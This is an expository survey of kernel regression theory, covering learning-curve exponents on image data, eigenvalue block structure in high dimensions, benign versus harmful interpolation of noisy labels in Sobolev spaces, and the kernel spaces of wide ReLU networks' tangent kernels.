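This agrees with the noiseless rate n^(−αr) for source exponents r below 2. Spigler, Geiger and Wyart tested the relation on images in *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods* (2019), before Simon and colleagues wrote their equations. They labelled MNIST digits as odd or even and split the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five. The test error fell like n^(−0.4) on MNIST and n^(−0.1) on CIFAR-10 with both Gaussian and Laplace kernels. Classification gave nearly the same exponents as regression.

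They then estimated the coefficients cⱼ by diagonalising a large kernel matrix and computed the sum beyond rank n. The decay of this sum gave predicted exponents of 0.36 and 0.07, close to the measured ones. However, each measured exponent comes from the last tenfold range of sample sizes, and the prediction uses the labels of many images. The prediction explains the learning curve by the spectrum of the target, but not why the labels have that spectrum.

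If the inputs fill a d-dimensional space, a target with t derivatives has a noiseless error of order n^(−2t/d), so an exponent β implies t = βd/2. Setting d to the number of pixel values, 784 for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10, gives implausibly large values of t, about 157 and 154. Spigler and colleagues instead estimated d from how the distance between an image and its nearest neighbour shrinks as the dataset grows. In d dimensions this distance falls like n^(−1/d), and the measured decay corresponds to about 15 dimensions for MNIST and 35 for CIFAR-10, which reduces t to about 3 and 1.75. This still treats the data as evenly spread across all 15 or 35 dimensions and the target as equally rough in each.

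### Polynomials in high dimension

When the number of inputs is large, the power law is a poor description at realistic sample sizes, and the eigenvalues form blocks instead. Suppose the inputs are uniform on the sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, and the kernel is a power series in the inner product,

K(x, x′) = ∑ₖ aₖ⟨x, x′⟩ᵏ, with aₖ > 0.

The kernel's eigenfunctions are polynomials called spherical harmonics. There are about dᵏ/k! of degree k, or 100 linear, 5,049 quadratic and 171,600 cubic ones when d = 100. At x = x′ the degree-k term of the kernel equals aₖ for every d. Since the eigenvalues sum to K(x, x), each of the roughly dᵏ/k! harmonics of degree k has an eigenvalue of order d^(−k). *Learning Curves and Prediction Persistence to Under-Regularization of Spectral Algorithms* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) states this block structure for large d.

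The equation for κ turns the blocks into sample sizes. High-degree modes individually have a tiny learnability of about μ/κ, but there are so many that together they add C/κ, where C is the sum of their eigenvalues. They act like a ridge parameter of C/n, so κ is of order 1/n even when ρ = 0. Up to constants, the learnability of degree k is then

1/(1 + dᵏ/n).

It is small when n is much less than dᵏ and close to 1 when n is much greater. For example, the kernel e^⟨x,x′⟩ with d = 100 has degree-k eigenvalues close to 100^(−k). The last column of the table gives the error for a noiseless target with a third of its variance in each of the degrees 1, 2 and 3.

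| n | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.19 |

At d = 100 the stages overlap and the error falls fairly steadily, but at d = 10,000 they separate. Between 100,000 and 10 million samples, the kernel has learned the linear part and little of the quadratic part, so a hundredfold increase in data lowers the error only from about 0.73 to 0.64. Behrooz Ghorbani and colleagues proved that the steps become exact in the limit of large d with n = d^γ samples. If γ is not a whole number, the error of kernel ridge regression tends to zero only for polynomials of degree below γ.

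Noise and a source condition produce plateaus of a different kind. If the target lies in the power space [H]^r with a norm that does not grow with d, its degree-k part has a mean square of at most about d^(−kr). Learning every degree up to p costs a variance of about d^p/n and leaves a bias of about d^(−(p+1)r). With r = 1, for example, the linear part has size 1/d, and estimating its d coefficients costs d/n, which pays off only when n exceeds d². From n = d to n = d² the best achievable error therefore stays at about 1/d. For general r, Lu and colleagues give the minimax error as d^(−ζ), where

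ζ = min(γ − p, (p + 1)r) and p is the whole part of γ/(r + 1).

The exponent ζ grows while γ increases by r, stays constant while γ increases by 1, and then repeats the pattern.

*Optimal Rates of Kernel Ridge Regression under Source Condition in Large Dimensions* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that ridge regression attains this rate for almost all γ when r is at most 1. For every r above 1, it fails to attain the rate at some values of γ, whereas in fixed dimension this saturation starts only above r = 2. *Large Dimensional Kernel Ridge Regression* (2026) also finds the plateaus and the earlier saturation for product kernels, so neither depends on the symmetry of the sphere.

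### Eigenvalues from the data covariance

Real images are far from uniform on a sphere, since a few directions carry most of their variance. The kernel's eigenfunctions also generally have no exact formula. *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) proposes an approximate formula for the eigenfunctions of rotation-invariant kernels, using only the covariance matrix of the inputs and the formula of the kernel.

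Let v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions, and let zᵢ be the i-th principal coordinate, rescaled to variance 1. On the sphere whose squared radius is the total variance, any rotation-invariant kernel is a power series ∑ₖ (bₖ/k!)⟨x, x′⟩ᵏ with nonnegative coefficients bₖ. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2h²)), bₖ is proportional to h^(−2k). The proposed eigenfunctions are products of Hermite polynomials, which are orthogonal under a Gaussian distribution and begin 1, z and (z² − 1)/√2. The product with degree mᵢ in coordinate i has the eigenvalue

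b_{m₁+m₂+…} · v₁^(m₁) · v₂^(m₂) · …

For a Gaussian kernel with h = 1 and variances v₁ = 0.1 and v₂ = 0.01, the eigenvalues relative to that of the constant are 0.1 for z₁ and 0.01 for both z₂ and the quadratic polynomial in z₁. A kernel method therefore learns a quadratic function of z₁ about as easily as a linear function of z₂, so unequal variances act as weights on the inputs. If all d variances equal 1/d and every bₖ is 1, the formula gives d^(−k), as on the sphere.

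The Gaussian kernel in one dimension shows where the formula comes from. Its features are 1, x/h, x²/(√2h²) and so on, all multiplied by e^(−x²/(2h²)). If h² is much larger than the input variance v, this factor is close to 1, and each feature varies far less than the one before it. The largest eigenfunction is then nearly constant and the next is nearly linear. The third is quadratic and orthogonal to the constant, so it is x² − v up to scale. Each eigenvalue is smaller than the previous one by a factor of v/h². For inputs uniform on [−1, 1], the same steps would give Legendre polynomials.

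Karkada and colleagues prove the formula for Gaussian inputs in two limits, one for a Gaussian kernel whose width tends to infinity and one for an inner-product kernel whose coefficients bₖ decrease ever faster with k. In both limits the kernel approaches a constant, but the relative sizes of the small eigenvalues still determine what it learns. For other data the formula is an empirical claim. *Learning between the peaks* relies on a weaker conjecture, that the target's squared coefficients have asymptotically the same distribution over the Hermite polynomials as over the true eigenfunctions.

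### Tests on images, and where the formula fails

Karkada and colleagues compared the predicted eigenvalues and eigenfunctions with numerically computed ones. The two matched closely for a Gaussian kernel on CIFAR-5m (over five million synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10), a Laplace kernel on SVHN (house numbers from street photographs) and a neural tangent kernel on ImageNet (photographs, here reduced to 32 by 32 pixels). For SVHN and ImageNet, the researchers first evened out the variances slightly and scaled all images to the same length, which brings the data closer to the theory's assumptions.

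To predict learning curves, they also needed the target's coefficients. They evaluated 30,000 Hermite polynomials on 80,000 labelled images, orthogonalised them one after another, and took inner products with the labels. Without the orthogonalisation, small departures from Gaussian data led them to overestimate some coefficients, and predictions for real labels were often far off. They then inserted the eigenvalues and coefficients into the equations for κ and the error. The predicted curves followed the measured ones for tasks such as vehicles versus animals on CIFAR-5m and even versus odd digits on SVHN. On ImageNet, the theory also predicted how many samples a kernel needs to learn individual polynomials, including the constant factors. The method never diagonalises a kernel matrix, and one set of coefficients serves every kernel. But it uses far more labelled images than many of the curves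 it predicts, so it explains the curves more than it forecasts them from small samples.

The formula requires three conditions, and Karkada and colleagues broke each one in turn.

- **Rapidly decreasing coefficients.** Each bₖ must be much larger than v₁·bₖ₊₁, so that every degree dominates the next. With a Gaussian kernel on synthetic data whose largest variance was 0.83, the predictions failed once the width fell to about 1.
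- **Variance spread over many directions.** The formula replaces the kernel by its values on a sphere, so the inputs must have similar lengths. For the Laplace kernel, agreement was good when (∑vᵢ)²/∑vᵢ², which counts the directions that carry the variance, was at least about 20, and it deteriorated below that. The neural tangent kernel of a ReLU network has the same weakness. The Gaussian kernel, which has no cusp at x = x′, does not need this condition.
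- **Inputs close to Gaussian.** The predictions worsened from CIFAR-10 to SVHN to MNIST, and were worst on a table of mushroom characteristics, where only the rough trend survived. The histograms of the leading principal coordinates became less Gaussian in the same order.

Karkada and colleagues give no precise measure of "Gaussian enough", so the last condition is hard to check in advance. Another problem with the Laplace kernel is that its coefficients bₖ grow so fast that the predicted eigenvalues eventually increase with degree, so the series has to stop at a degree between 5 and 10.

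### The same order in networks that learn features

The eigenvalues also predict how long neural networks take to learn each polynomial. Karkada and colleagues trained fully connected ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 8,192 neurons, scaled so that their features change during training. The target was a single Hermite polynomial of either 200-dimensional Gaussian inputs or CIFAR-5m images, and every step used a fresh batch of 1,024 inputs. Training time, measured as the learning rate times the number of steps until the training error fell to 0.1, was proportional to μ^(−1/2), where μ is the eigenvalue that the formula gives for the network's tangent kernel at initialisation. The exponent stayed the same when they changed the width, depth, learning rate, batch size and input variances.

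In the kernel regime, gradient flow learns a polynomial with eigenvalue μ in a time proportional to 1/μ. Karkada and colleagues found the same scaling in networks whose outputs they rescaled to keep the features nearly fixed. A polynomial whose eigenvalue is 10,000 times smaller therefore takes 10,000 times as long to learn in the kernel regime, but only 100 times as long with feature learning. Rescaling the outputs in the opposite direction gave an exponent of about 0.4, which they suspect depends on the training settings.

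Feature learning preserved the order in which the kernel learns polynomials but shortened the delays between them. Each network was trained on only one polynomial, so the experiment could not test whether learning one part of a target can speed up another. It also measured training time with unlimited fresh data, and the error a network reaches from a fixed sample may follow a different rule.

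## Smooth functions that fit noisy labels exactly

Practitioners often train neural networks to fit every training label, including the wrong ones. In the kernel regime, the trained network approaches the minimum-norm interpolant, the smoothest function through all the data. For Sobolev kernels, theorems covering a wide range of cases show that when the labels are noisy and the input dimension d is fixed, this interpolant's excess risk stays above a positive constant however large the sample.

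### How a wrong label spoils its neighbourhood

The kernel 1 + min(x, y) gives a simple example, because its minimum-norm interpolant joins neighbouring samples with straight lines. Suppose the target is zero, so the labels are independent noise with variance σ². At a fraction u of the way between two neighbouring samples with labels ε₁ and ε₂, the interpolant equals (1 − u)ε₁ + uε₂, which has mean square ((1 − u)² + u²)σ². Averaging over u gives an excess risk of ⅔σ² for every sample size n, apart from a small correction at the ends of the interval. More samples shorten the gaps but don't reduce the noise in the labels at either end of each gap.

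In d dimensions, n samples in a region of volume 1 typically lie about n^(−1/d) apart. One way to fit the noise is to place a separate bump on each sample. A bump of height 1 and width δ has s-th derivatives of size δ^(−s) over a volume of δ^d, so its squared H^s norm is of order δ^(d−2s). With δ = n^(−1/d), the n bumps together cost about

n · n^((2s−d)/d) = n^(2s/d).

The minimum-norm interpolant costs no more than this, up to a constant, so most samples have at most about n^((2s−d)/d) of the squared norm in their neighbourhood. A Sobolev inequality turns this into a limit on how fast the function can move away from its value at a sample x₀. For ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ R,

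|f(x) − f(x₀)|² ≤ C · R^(2s−d) · (squared norm of f within 2R of x₀).

If R = c·n^(−1/d), the powers of n cancel and the right-hand side is at most a constant times c^(2s−d). For small enough c, a function that fits a wrong label is therefore wrong throughout a ball of radius c·n^(−1/d). Each ball has volume of order 1/n, and a fixed fraction of the n labels is noticeably wrong, so the balls together fill a fixed share of the input space and the excess risk cannot go to zero as n grows.

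### The theorems and their conditions

*Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon* (Rakhlin and Zhai, 2018) proved this for the Laplace kernel. *Kernel interpolation in Sobolev spaces is not consistent in low dimensions* (Buchholz, 2022) extended the result to other Sobolev spaces, and Haas and colleagues extended it to functions that fit only part of the noise. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) studies the spaces W^(k,p), whose norm uses the integrals of the p-th powers of derivatives up to order k. For p = 2 this space is H^k. For other p it is not an RKHS, and the interpolant can't be found by solving a linear system.

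| Result | Space | Functions covered | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakhlin and Zhai | Laplace kernel, odd d | Minimum-norm interpolant, any bandwidth | +1 or −1, equally likely |
| Buchholz | H^s with d/2 < s < 3d/4 | Minimum-norm interpolant, any bandwidth below 1 | Gaussian |
| Haas and colleagues | H^s with d/2 < s < 3d/4 | Training error below σ² by a fixed fraction, norm within a constant factor of the minimum | Gaussian |
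| Karhadkar and colleagues | W^(k,p) with d/p < k < 1.5d/p | Interpolants with a norm at most γ times the minimum | Labels worse than the best prediction by a fixed amount, with positive probability |

All four results assume a fixed dimension, a bounded region and an input density bounded above and below by positive constants. The first three also assume that the target is smooth and not identically zero, and they allow the bandwidth to depend on the data. The nonzero condition matters when the bandwidth is much shorter than the distance between samples. The interpolant then has narrow spikes at the samples and is almost zero elsewhere, so its error comes from missing the target rather than from spreading the noise. If the target were zero, this interpolant would have little error.

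The result of Haas and colleagues applies to ordinary training, which rarely reaches an exact fit. Kernel gradient flow stopped at any time, with any ridge parameter, never has a larger norm than the minimum-norm interpolant. Once its training error falls, for example, 10% below the noise variance σ², its excess risk is bounded away from zero. Optimally regularised regression avoids this because its training error stays close to σ².

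Karhadkar and colleagues prove an excess risk of at least C·γ^(−pd/(kp−d)), where C does not depend on n. The bound depends on γ because the radius of the balls shrinks as the allowed norm grows. With d = 3 and p = k = 2, the exponent is −6, so the lower bound for a function with twice the minimum norm is 64 times smaller than for a function with the minimum norm. Their theorem covers many losses besides squared error, but not classification losses, which can be zero even when the prediction doesn't match the label exactly.

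The upper limits on s and k come from pairs of samples that lie very close together. Let δᵢ be the distance from sample i to its nearest neighbour. The chance that δᵢ < R is of order nR^d for small R. The squared norm of a bump of width δᵢ scales as δᵢ^(d−2s), so its mean is finite only for s < d, and its variance only for s < 3d/4. For s > d, as Buchholz points out, the closest pair determines the interpolant's norm, and the ball argument no longer works. The allowed range contains no whole number for d = 1 or d = 2, and only s = 2 for d = 3, so it excludes the example with straight lines, where s = d = 1.

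### Smoother spaces and noiseless labels

Buchholz conjectures that interpolation with smoother kernels also fails in fixed dimension. Haas and colleagues prove this in expectation for every order s > d/2, for kernels on the sphere that depend only on the inner product of the inputs. These include the tangent kernels of ReLU networks. The excess risk is at least a constant times σ² whenever the ridge parameter is below a multiple of n^(−2s/d) and training runs longer than a multiple of n^(2s/d). For a target in H¹ on the circle, an H¹ kernel and 1,000 samples, ridge parameters of order 10^(−6) or less are harmful, while the best one is about 0.01.

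A weaker conclusion holds more generally. Yang (2025), in *Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation*, reports that Li, Zhang and Lin proved in 2024 that the interpolant's excess risk cannot fall at any polynomial rate in n. Their result assumes a Hölder-continuous kernel and an embedding condition that Sobolev kernels satisfy. Yang removes the Hölder condition and also measures the error in the norms of the power spaces [H]^r. For Sobolev kernels of any order, the error grows without limit in each of these norms with 0 < r < 1. *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions* (2022) shows that interpolation with translation-invariant kernels and fixed inputs is inconsistent, whatever the bandwidth.

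These results do not apply when the labels are noiseless, in which case the minimum-norm interpolant converges to the target at the rate n^(−αr), for r up to 2. *Kernel interpolation in Sobolev spaces of hybrid regularity* (2025) gives error estimates of this kind for inputs on sparse grids, which reduce the number of samples needed in high dimension.

### Kernels and activations with narrow spikes

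The ball argument requires steep slopes to be expensive. Haas and colleagues make them cheap by adding a second kernel, of small height ρₙ and very short bandwidth wₙ, to an ordinary smooth kernel K₀:

K(x, x′) = K₀(x, x′) + ρₙ e^(−‖x−x′‖/wₙ).

If wₙ is far below the smallest distance between samples, the second term adds ρₙ to the diagonal of the kernel matrix and almost nothing elsewhere. At a new input it is practically zero. The minimum-norm interpolant therefore predicts

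f(x) ≈ k₀(x)ᵀ (G₀ + ρₙI)⁻¹ y,

where k₀(x) and G₀ are the kernel vector and matrix of K₀. This is kernel ridge regression with ridge parameter ρₙ/n, and only at the samples themselves do narrow spikes carry the function to the noisy labels.

Haas and colleagues prove that the excess risk tends to zero in any fixed dimension if ρₙ → 0, nρₙ⁴ → ∞ and wₙ is slightly smaller than n^(−2/d)/ln n. The typical distance between the closest two of n random points is n^(−2/d). For 1,000 samples on a line, the condition on wₙ requires spikes narrower than about 6 × 10^(−8), while the typical gap between samples is 0.001. If K₀ is a suitable Sobolev kernel and ρₙ is chosen well, the interpolant attains the minimax rate up to a factor of log² n.

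If both kernels are Laplace kernels, the RKHS is the same Sobolev space for every n, but the equivalence constants grow without bound as the spikes narrow, so the negative theorems no longer cover the interpolant. The only gain over ridge regression is that the function passes through the labels. The user must still choose ρₙ, as they would a ridge parameter.

The same idea works for wide networks. Every inner-product kernel that is valid on spheres of all dimensions is the tangent kernel of a two-layer network with a suitable activation. For a narrow spike, this activation is close to a fast sine wave of small amplitude. Haas and colleagues therefore replaced the ReLU by roughly

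max(0, t) + 0.014 · sin(100t + π/4).

The experiment used 15 random points on a circle, with labels y = x₁ + ε and Gaussian noise of variance 0.25, to train two-layer networks with 20,000 hidden neurons close to the kernel regime. The ReLU network fitted the labels with a curve that was too smooth, and its test error rose during training. With a sine term added to the activation, the network quickly fitted all 15 labels and had a nearly optimal test error. The sine parts of the neurons added up at the training points and cancelled between them, so the ReLU part of the trained network alone gave the signal without the noise. Other amplitudes and frequencies of the sine term worked less well, and it is unclear how to design such activations for larger architectures and datasets.

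### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies learning methods by the limit of their test error as the sample size n grows and the task stays fixed. For kernel regression without a ridge, how fast the kernel's eigenvalues fall determines the class.

| Overfitting | Limit of mean squared error, noise included | Eigenvalues | Example |
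|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | σ² | j^(−1)(log j)^(−a), a > 1 | No common kernel in fixed dimension |
| Tempered | Finite, above σ² | j^(−α), α > 1 | Laplace kernel, ReLU tangent kernel |
| Catastrophic | Infinite | j^(−log j) or faster | Gaussian kernel |

The tempered limit follows from the noise factor A = n/(n − ∑ⱼLⱼ²) and the fact that, without a ridge, the learnabilities Lⱼ add up to n. For a power law with exponent α, integration by parts shows that ∑ⱼLⱼ² is close to (1 − 1/α)n, so A tends to α. The test error therefore tends to ασ² and the excess risk to (α − 1)σ². *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) extends the classification beyond these examples. Let r_k be the sum of all eigenvalues after the k-th, divided by the largest of them. Overfitting is benign if k/r_k tends to zero, tempered if it tends to a positive number and catastrophic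 if it tends to infinity. For a power law the limit is α − 1.

The Gaussian assumption behind the learning-curve equations can make the predicted constant wrong. The Laplace kernel on a d-dimensional set has α = 1 + 1/d, so the predicted excess risk is σ²/d. For d = 1 this gives σ², but with many samples the Laplace interpolant approaches straight-line interpolation, whose excess risk is ⅔σ². The prediction is therefore 50% too high, though it gets the class of overfitting right.

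Mallinar and colleagues also found tempered overfitting in networks that learn features. They trained residual networks on house-number images with some labels flipped. When the networks were trained until they fitted every label, test error grew roughly linearly with the share of flipped labels, and adding samples did not remove it. With early stopping, the error approached zero as the number of samples grew. *Deep lifts* (2026) bounds the error of deep networks that fit corrupted labels, and the bound levels off at a value proportional to the share of corrupted labels.

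Memorising noisy labels does not by itself determine how harmful the overfitting is. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) compares two rules that store the same noisy labels. The nearest-neighbour rule gives each new input the label of the closest training point, and its excess risk is about 0.12. The other rule returns a stored label only at the exact training input and takes a majority vote everywhere else, and its excess risk is 0.001.

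### When the dimension grows with the sample

In high dimension, ordinary kernels behave like the spiky ones. Suppose the inputs are uniform on a sphere and the kernel is e^⟨x,x′⟩, with d = 10,000 and n = 1,000,000. Distinct inputs are almost orthogonal, so the kernel's terms of degree 2 and above add about 0.72 to each diagonal entry of the kernel matrix and very little to the other entries. These terms therefore act as a built-in ridge. The equation for κ gives A ≈ 1.02, so fitting all the noise adds only about 2% of σ² to the error. However, the kernel learns little beyond the linear part of the target.

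Many inputs are not sufficient, however, because the norm also matters. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, study linear regression with independent input coordinates. They split these into a few signal coordinates and many noise-fitting coordinates of equal variance s². For the Euclidean norm, with m noise-fitting coordinates, the minimum-norm interpolant overfits benignly if

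s²m ≪ n ≪ m,

and the signal coordinates are few compared with n. Similar conditions suffice for ℓ_p norms with p > 1, the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the weights. For p = 1 the conclusion can fail. With inputs that are +1 or −1 up to scale, the excess risk can grow at least like σ² log n, although earlier authors had proved benign overfitting for Gaussian inputs.

Interpolation can even beat every earlier stopping time. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, let n and d grow in proportion and give a fraction ε of the training points random labels, while the rest follow a linear rule. The outcome depends on a ratio b, the strength of the kernel's higher-order part divided by that of its linear part. From their formulas, the critical value is

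b⋆ = (1 − a²)/a², where a = (1 − ε)√(2/π).

If b < b⋆, the built-in ridge is too weak and early stopping helps. If b > b⋆, the test error falls until the end of training, but the ridge is too strong. At b = b⋆, the interpolant has the lowest test error that any kernel in the family reaches at any time in training. With 20% random labels, b⋆ is about 1.45. The kernel e^⟨x,x′⟩ has b ≈ 0.72, so it needs early stopping.

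Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also trained networks on 5,600 images of cats and dogs with correct labels and 1,400 images of cars with random ones. Smaller and shallower networks eventually got worse at telling cats from dogs. Large, deep convolutional networks did best after they had fitted all the random labels, and the result was similar when the random labels were on cats and dogs. This differs from the house-number experiment, where stopping early clearly helped. A fixed-kernel theory cannot account for this difference, because it does not explain how training would produce features with a favourable ratio b.

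### What norm-based bounds say about these interpolants

A common way to guarantee generalisation is to bound the norm of the learned function. If the kernel satisfies K(x, x) ≤ 1 and the loss has bounded slope, then for every function with norm at most B, the gap between test and training error is at most a constant multiple of B/√n. The bound helps only if B grows more slowly than √n.

B grows faster when the labels are noisy. The expected squared norm of the function that interpolates pure noise is σ² times the trace of G⁻¹. About half the eigenvalues of G are at most of order n^(1−2s/d), so the trace is at least of order n^(2s/d), and Buchholz proves a matching upper bound for s < 3d/4. Since s > d/2, B/√n increases with n. For the Laplace kernel in three dimensions, s = 2 and B/√n grows like n^(1/6). With all constants set to 1, the bound is about 3 at 1,000 samples and 10 at a million,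 while the actual excess risk stays roughly constant. For the Gaussian kernel, the norm grows exponentially with the sample size.

The bound also fails when interpolation is harmless. The interpolant's squared norm under the spiky kernel itself is about σ²n/ρₙ, so the bound behaves like σ/√ρₙ, which tends to infinity as ρₙ → 0 even though the excess risk tends to zero.

A fixed Sobolev norm is larger for the harmless interpolant than for the harmful one. The harmless interpolant's spikes, of width n^(−2/d), have a total squared H^s norm of order n^(4s/d−1), up to logarithmic factors. With d = 3 and s = 2, this is n^(5/3), compared with n^(4/3) for the harmful interpolant.

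## The kernel spaces of very wide neural networks

The theorems about harmful interpolation apply to very wide ReLU networks because the RKHS of their tangent kernel is a Sobolev space. The order of this space depends on the input dimension and on how smooth the activation is at its kink. For ReLU, the order does not depend on the number of layers.

### From gradient descent to kernel gradient flow

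Write f(x; θ) for the output of a network with parameters θ, and let gradient flow minimise the training error. The parameters then change at the rate

dθ/dt = −(2/n) ∑ᵢ (f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ; θ),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. By the chain rule, the output at any input x changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = −(2/n) ∑ᵢ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), where Kₜ(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(x; θₜ), ∇f(x′; θₜ)⟩.

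These equations hold for a network of any width. They describe gradient flow in the RKHS of Kₜ, except that the kernel changes as the parameters move. If Kₜ stays equal to a fixed kernel K, the solution is

f_t(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀ (I − e^(−2tG/n)) G⁻¹ (y − f₀),

where f₀ is the random function that the network computes before training, and the last bracket contains its values at the training inputs. With f₀ = 0 this is the formula for kernel gradient flow.

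Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced the neural tangent kernel in 2018 and showed that it stays fixed in the infinite-width limit. A network with one hidden layer of m neurons shows why:

f(x) = (1/√m) ∑ⱼ vⱼ σ(⟨wⱼ, x⟩).

Here σ is the activation, and the weights start as independent standard normal variables. The derivative of f with respect to each weight is of order 1/√m, so each weight moves by about 1/√m during training. Each neuron then changes the output by about 1/√m · 1/√m = 1/m, and the m neurons together change it by an amount of order 1. With m = 10,000, weights of typical size 1 move by about 0.01, which is enough to fit the data. The kernel is an average over neurons that have barely changed, so it barely changes. If f had a factor 1/m instead of 1/√m, the weights would have to move by amounts of order 1, and the features would change.

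Equivalently, the network stays close to its linearisation

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ⟨θ − θ₀, ∇f(x; θ₀)⟩,

whose gradient does not depend on θ. As Vakili, Bromberg and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Neural Networks*, explain, the error of this approximation is at most the squared distance that the parameters travel times the norm of the network's matrix of second derivatives. The distance does not grow with the width, and the second derivatives shrink.

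### The NTK and its companion, the NNGP kernel

As m grows, the average over random neurons converges to its expected value, which gives the NTK:

K(x, x′) = E[σ(⟨w, x⟩)σ(⟨w, x′⟩)] + ⟨x, x′⟩ · E[σ′(⟨w, x⟩)σ′(⟨w, x′⟩)].

The first term comes from the outer weights vⱼ and the second from the inner weights wⱼ.

Before training, the network's output is a sum of m independent contributions with mean zero, so by the central limit theorem the outputs at any set of inputs become jointly Gaussian as m grows. Their covariance is the first term, called the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel. It is also the tangent kernel of a network in which only the outer weights are trained.

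For ReLU, Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, write both kernels in closed form. If the inputs have length 1 and inner product u, and a factor √2 multiplies the output, then

κ₀(u) = (π − arccos u)/π and κ₁(u) = (u(π − arccos u) + √(1 − u²))/π,

the NNGP kernel is κ₁(u) and the NTK is uκ₀(u) + κ₁(u). The function κ₀ is twice the probability that a random neuron is active for both inputs. The NTK equals 2 for identical inputs, about 0.32 for perpendicular ones and 0 for opposite ones.

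With more layers, the same two functions apply repeatedly. For L hidden layers, the NNGP kernel Σ_L and the NTK N_L follow from

Σ_L = κ₁(Σ_{L−1}) and N_L = Σ_L + N_{L−1} · κ₀(Σ_{L−1}),

starting from Σ₀ = N₀ = u.

### Why nearly identical inputs determine the space

Let S^d be the unit sphere in d + 1 dimensions, and suppose that the inputs are uniform on it. On the circle S¹, the inner product is u = cos φ, where φ is the angle between the inputs. The eigenfunctions are waves in the angle, and the eigenvalues are the Fourier coefficients of the kernel as a function of φ. For nearly identical inputs, the ReLU NTK is

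uκ₀(u) + κ₁(u) ≈ 2 − (√2/π)(1 − u)^(1/2) ≈ 2 − |φ|/π,

so it has a kink at φ = 0. Whole powers of 1 − u produce no kink, because a polynomial in cos φ contains only finitely many frequencies. The kernel is also infinitely differentiable for all u strictly between −1 and 1, so only its behaviour at the two endpoints affects the high frequencies. The coefficients of a function with kinks fall like 1/k², as for the triangle wave, and the RKHS is therefore H¹, apart from a restriction at odd frequencies that biases remove.

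Bietti and Bach (2020), in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*, prove the corresponding result on spheres of any dimension. On S^d, the eigenfunctions are spherical harmonics, and their degree k replaces the frequency. If the lowest non-integer power of 1 − u in the kernel's expansion is (1 − u)^ν, the eigenvalues fall like k^(−d−2ν) and the RKHS is H^(d/2+ν), unless a matching term at u = −1 cancels this one.

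The exponent ν depends on the activation. *Beyond ReLU* (Holzmüller and Schölpple, 2026) studies activations that are infinitely differentiable except at zero, where the s-th derivative is the first to jump (s = 1 for ReLU). It proves that the NNGP kernel contains the power (1 − u)^(s+1/2). A rough estimate gives the same exponent. If two inputs are a small angle φ apart, the kink of a random neuron falls between them with probability proportional to φ. The part of the activation that causes the jump then has size of order φ^s at both inputs, so it contributes order φ^(2s) to the product. Multiplying by the probability gives order φ^(2s+1), or (1 − u)^(s+1/2).

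The NTK also contains the derivative σ′, which loses one order of smoothness and contributes the lower power (1 − u)^(s−1/2). The spaces are therefore

NTK: H^(d/2+s−1/2) and NNGP: H^(d/2+s+1/2).

For ReLU, the NTK space is H^(d/2+1/2) and the NNGP space is H^(d/2+3/2). The formulas hold for networks with biases, though the NNGP formula requires the biases to be initialised randomly. They also hold without biases if the network has at least two hidden layers and the activation is neither even nor odd.

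El Khoury, Vaiter and colleagues (2026) show in *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* that, for one hidden layer of ReLU neurons with biases, the NTK space on a bounded p-dimensional region such as a cube is H^((p+1)/2). As on the sphere, the smoothness order is half the dimension of the input set plus one half.

### Other activations, and networks without biases

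Holzmüller and Schölpple's results cover most common activations. The table assumes L hidden layers and the conditions on biases above.

| Activation | First jump | NTK space | NNGP space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step function | s = 0 | Not defined | H^(d/2+2^(−L)) |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU, SELU | s = 1 | H^(d/2+1/2) | H^(d/2+3/2) |
| CELU, squared ReLU | s = 2 | H^(d/2+3/2) | H^(d/2+5/2) |
| GELU, SiLU, sigmoid, tanh | None | Inside every H^t | Inside every H^t |
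| Polynomial of degree p | None | Polynomials up to degree p^L | Polynomials up to degree p^L |

CELU is a ReLU-like function that approaches a constant exponentially for negative inputs. It gives the same NTK space as the squared ReLU although it grows only linearly, so the space depends on the activation's behaviour at zero, not its growth at infinity. A smoother activation also strengthens spectral bias. On the circle, gradient flow learns frequency k in time proportional to k² with ReLU and k⁴ with CELU, so a frequency ten times higher takes 100 times as long to learn with ReLU and 10,000 times as long with CELU.

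For GELU, sigmoid and similar activations, the eigenvalues fall faster than any power of k but stay positive. The RKHS contains all polynomials, so the kernel can approximate any continuous function, but a target with only finitely many derivatives lies far outside the space. A polynomial activation leaves only finitely many positive eigenvalues. A network with a cubic activation can learn only polynomials of degree up to 3 with one hidden layer, and up to 81 with four.

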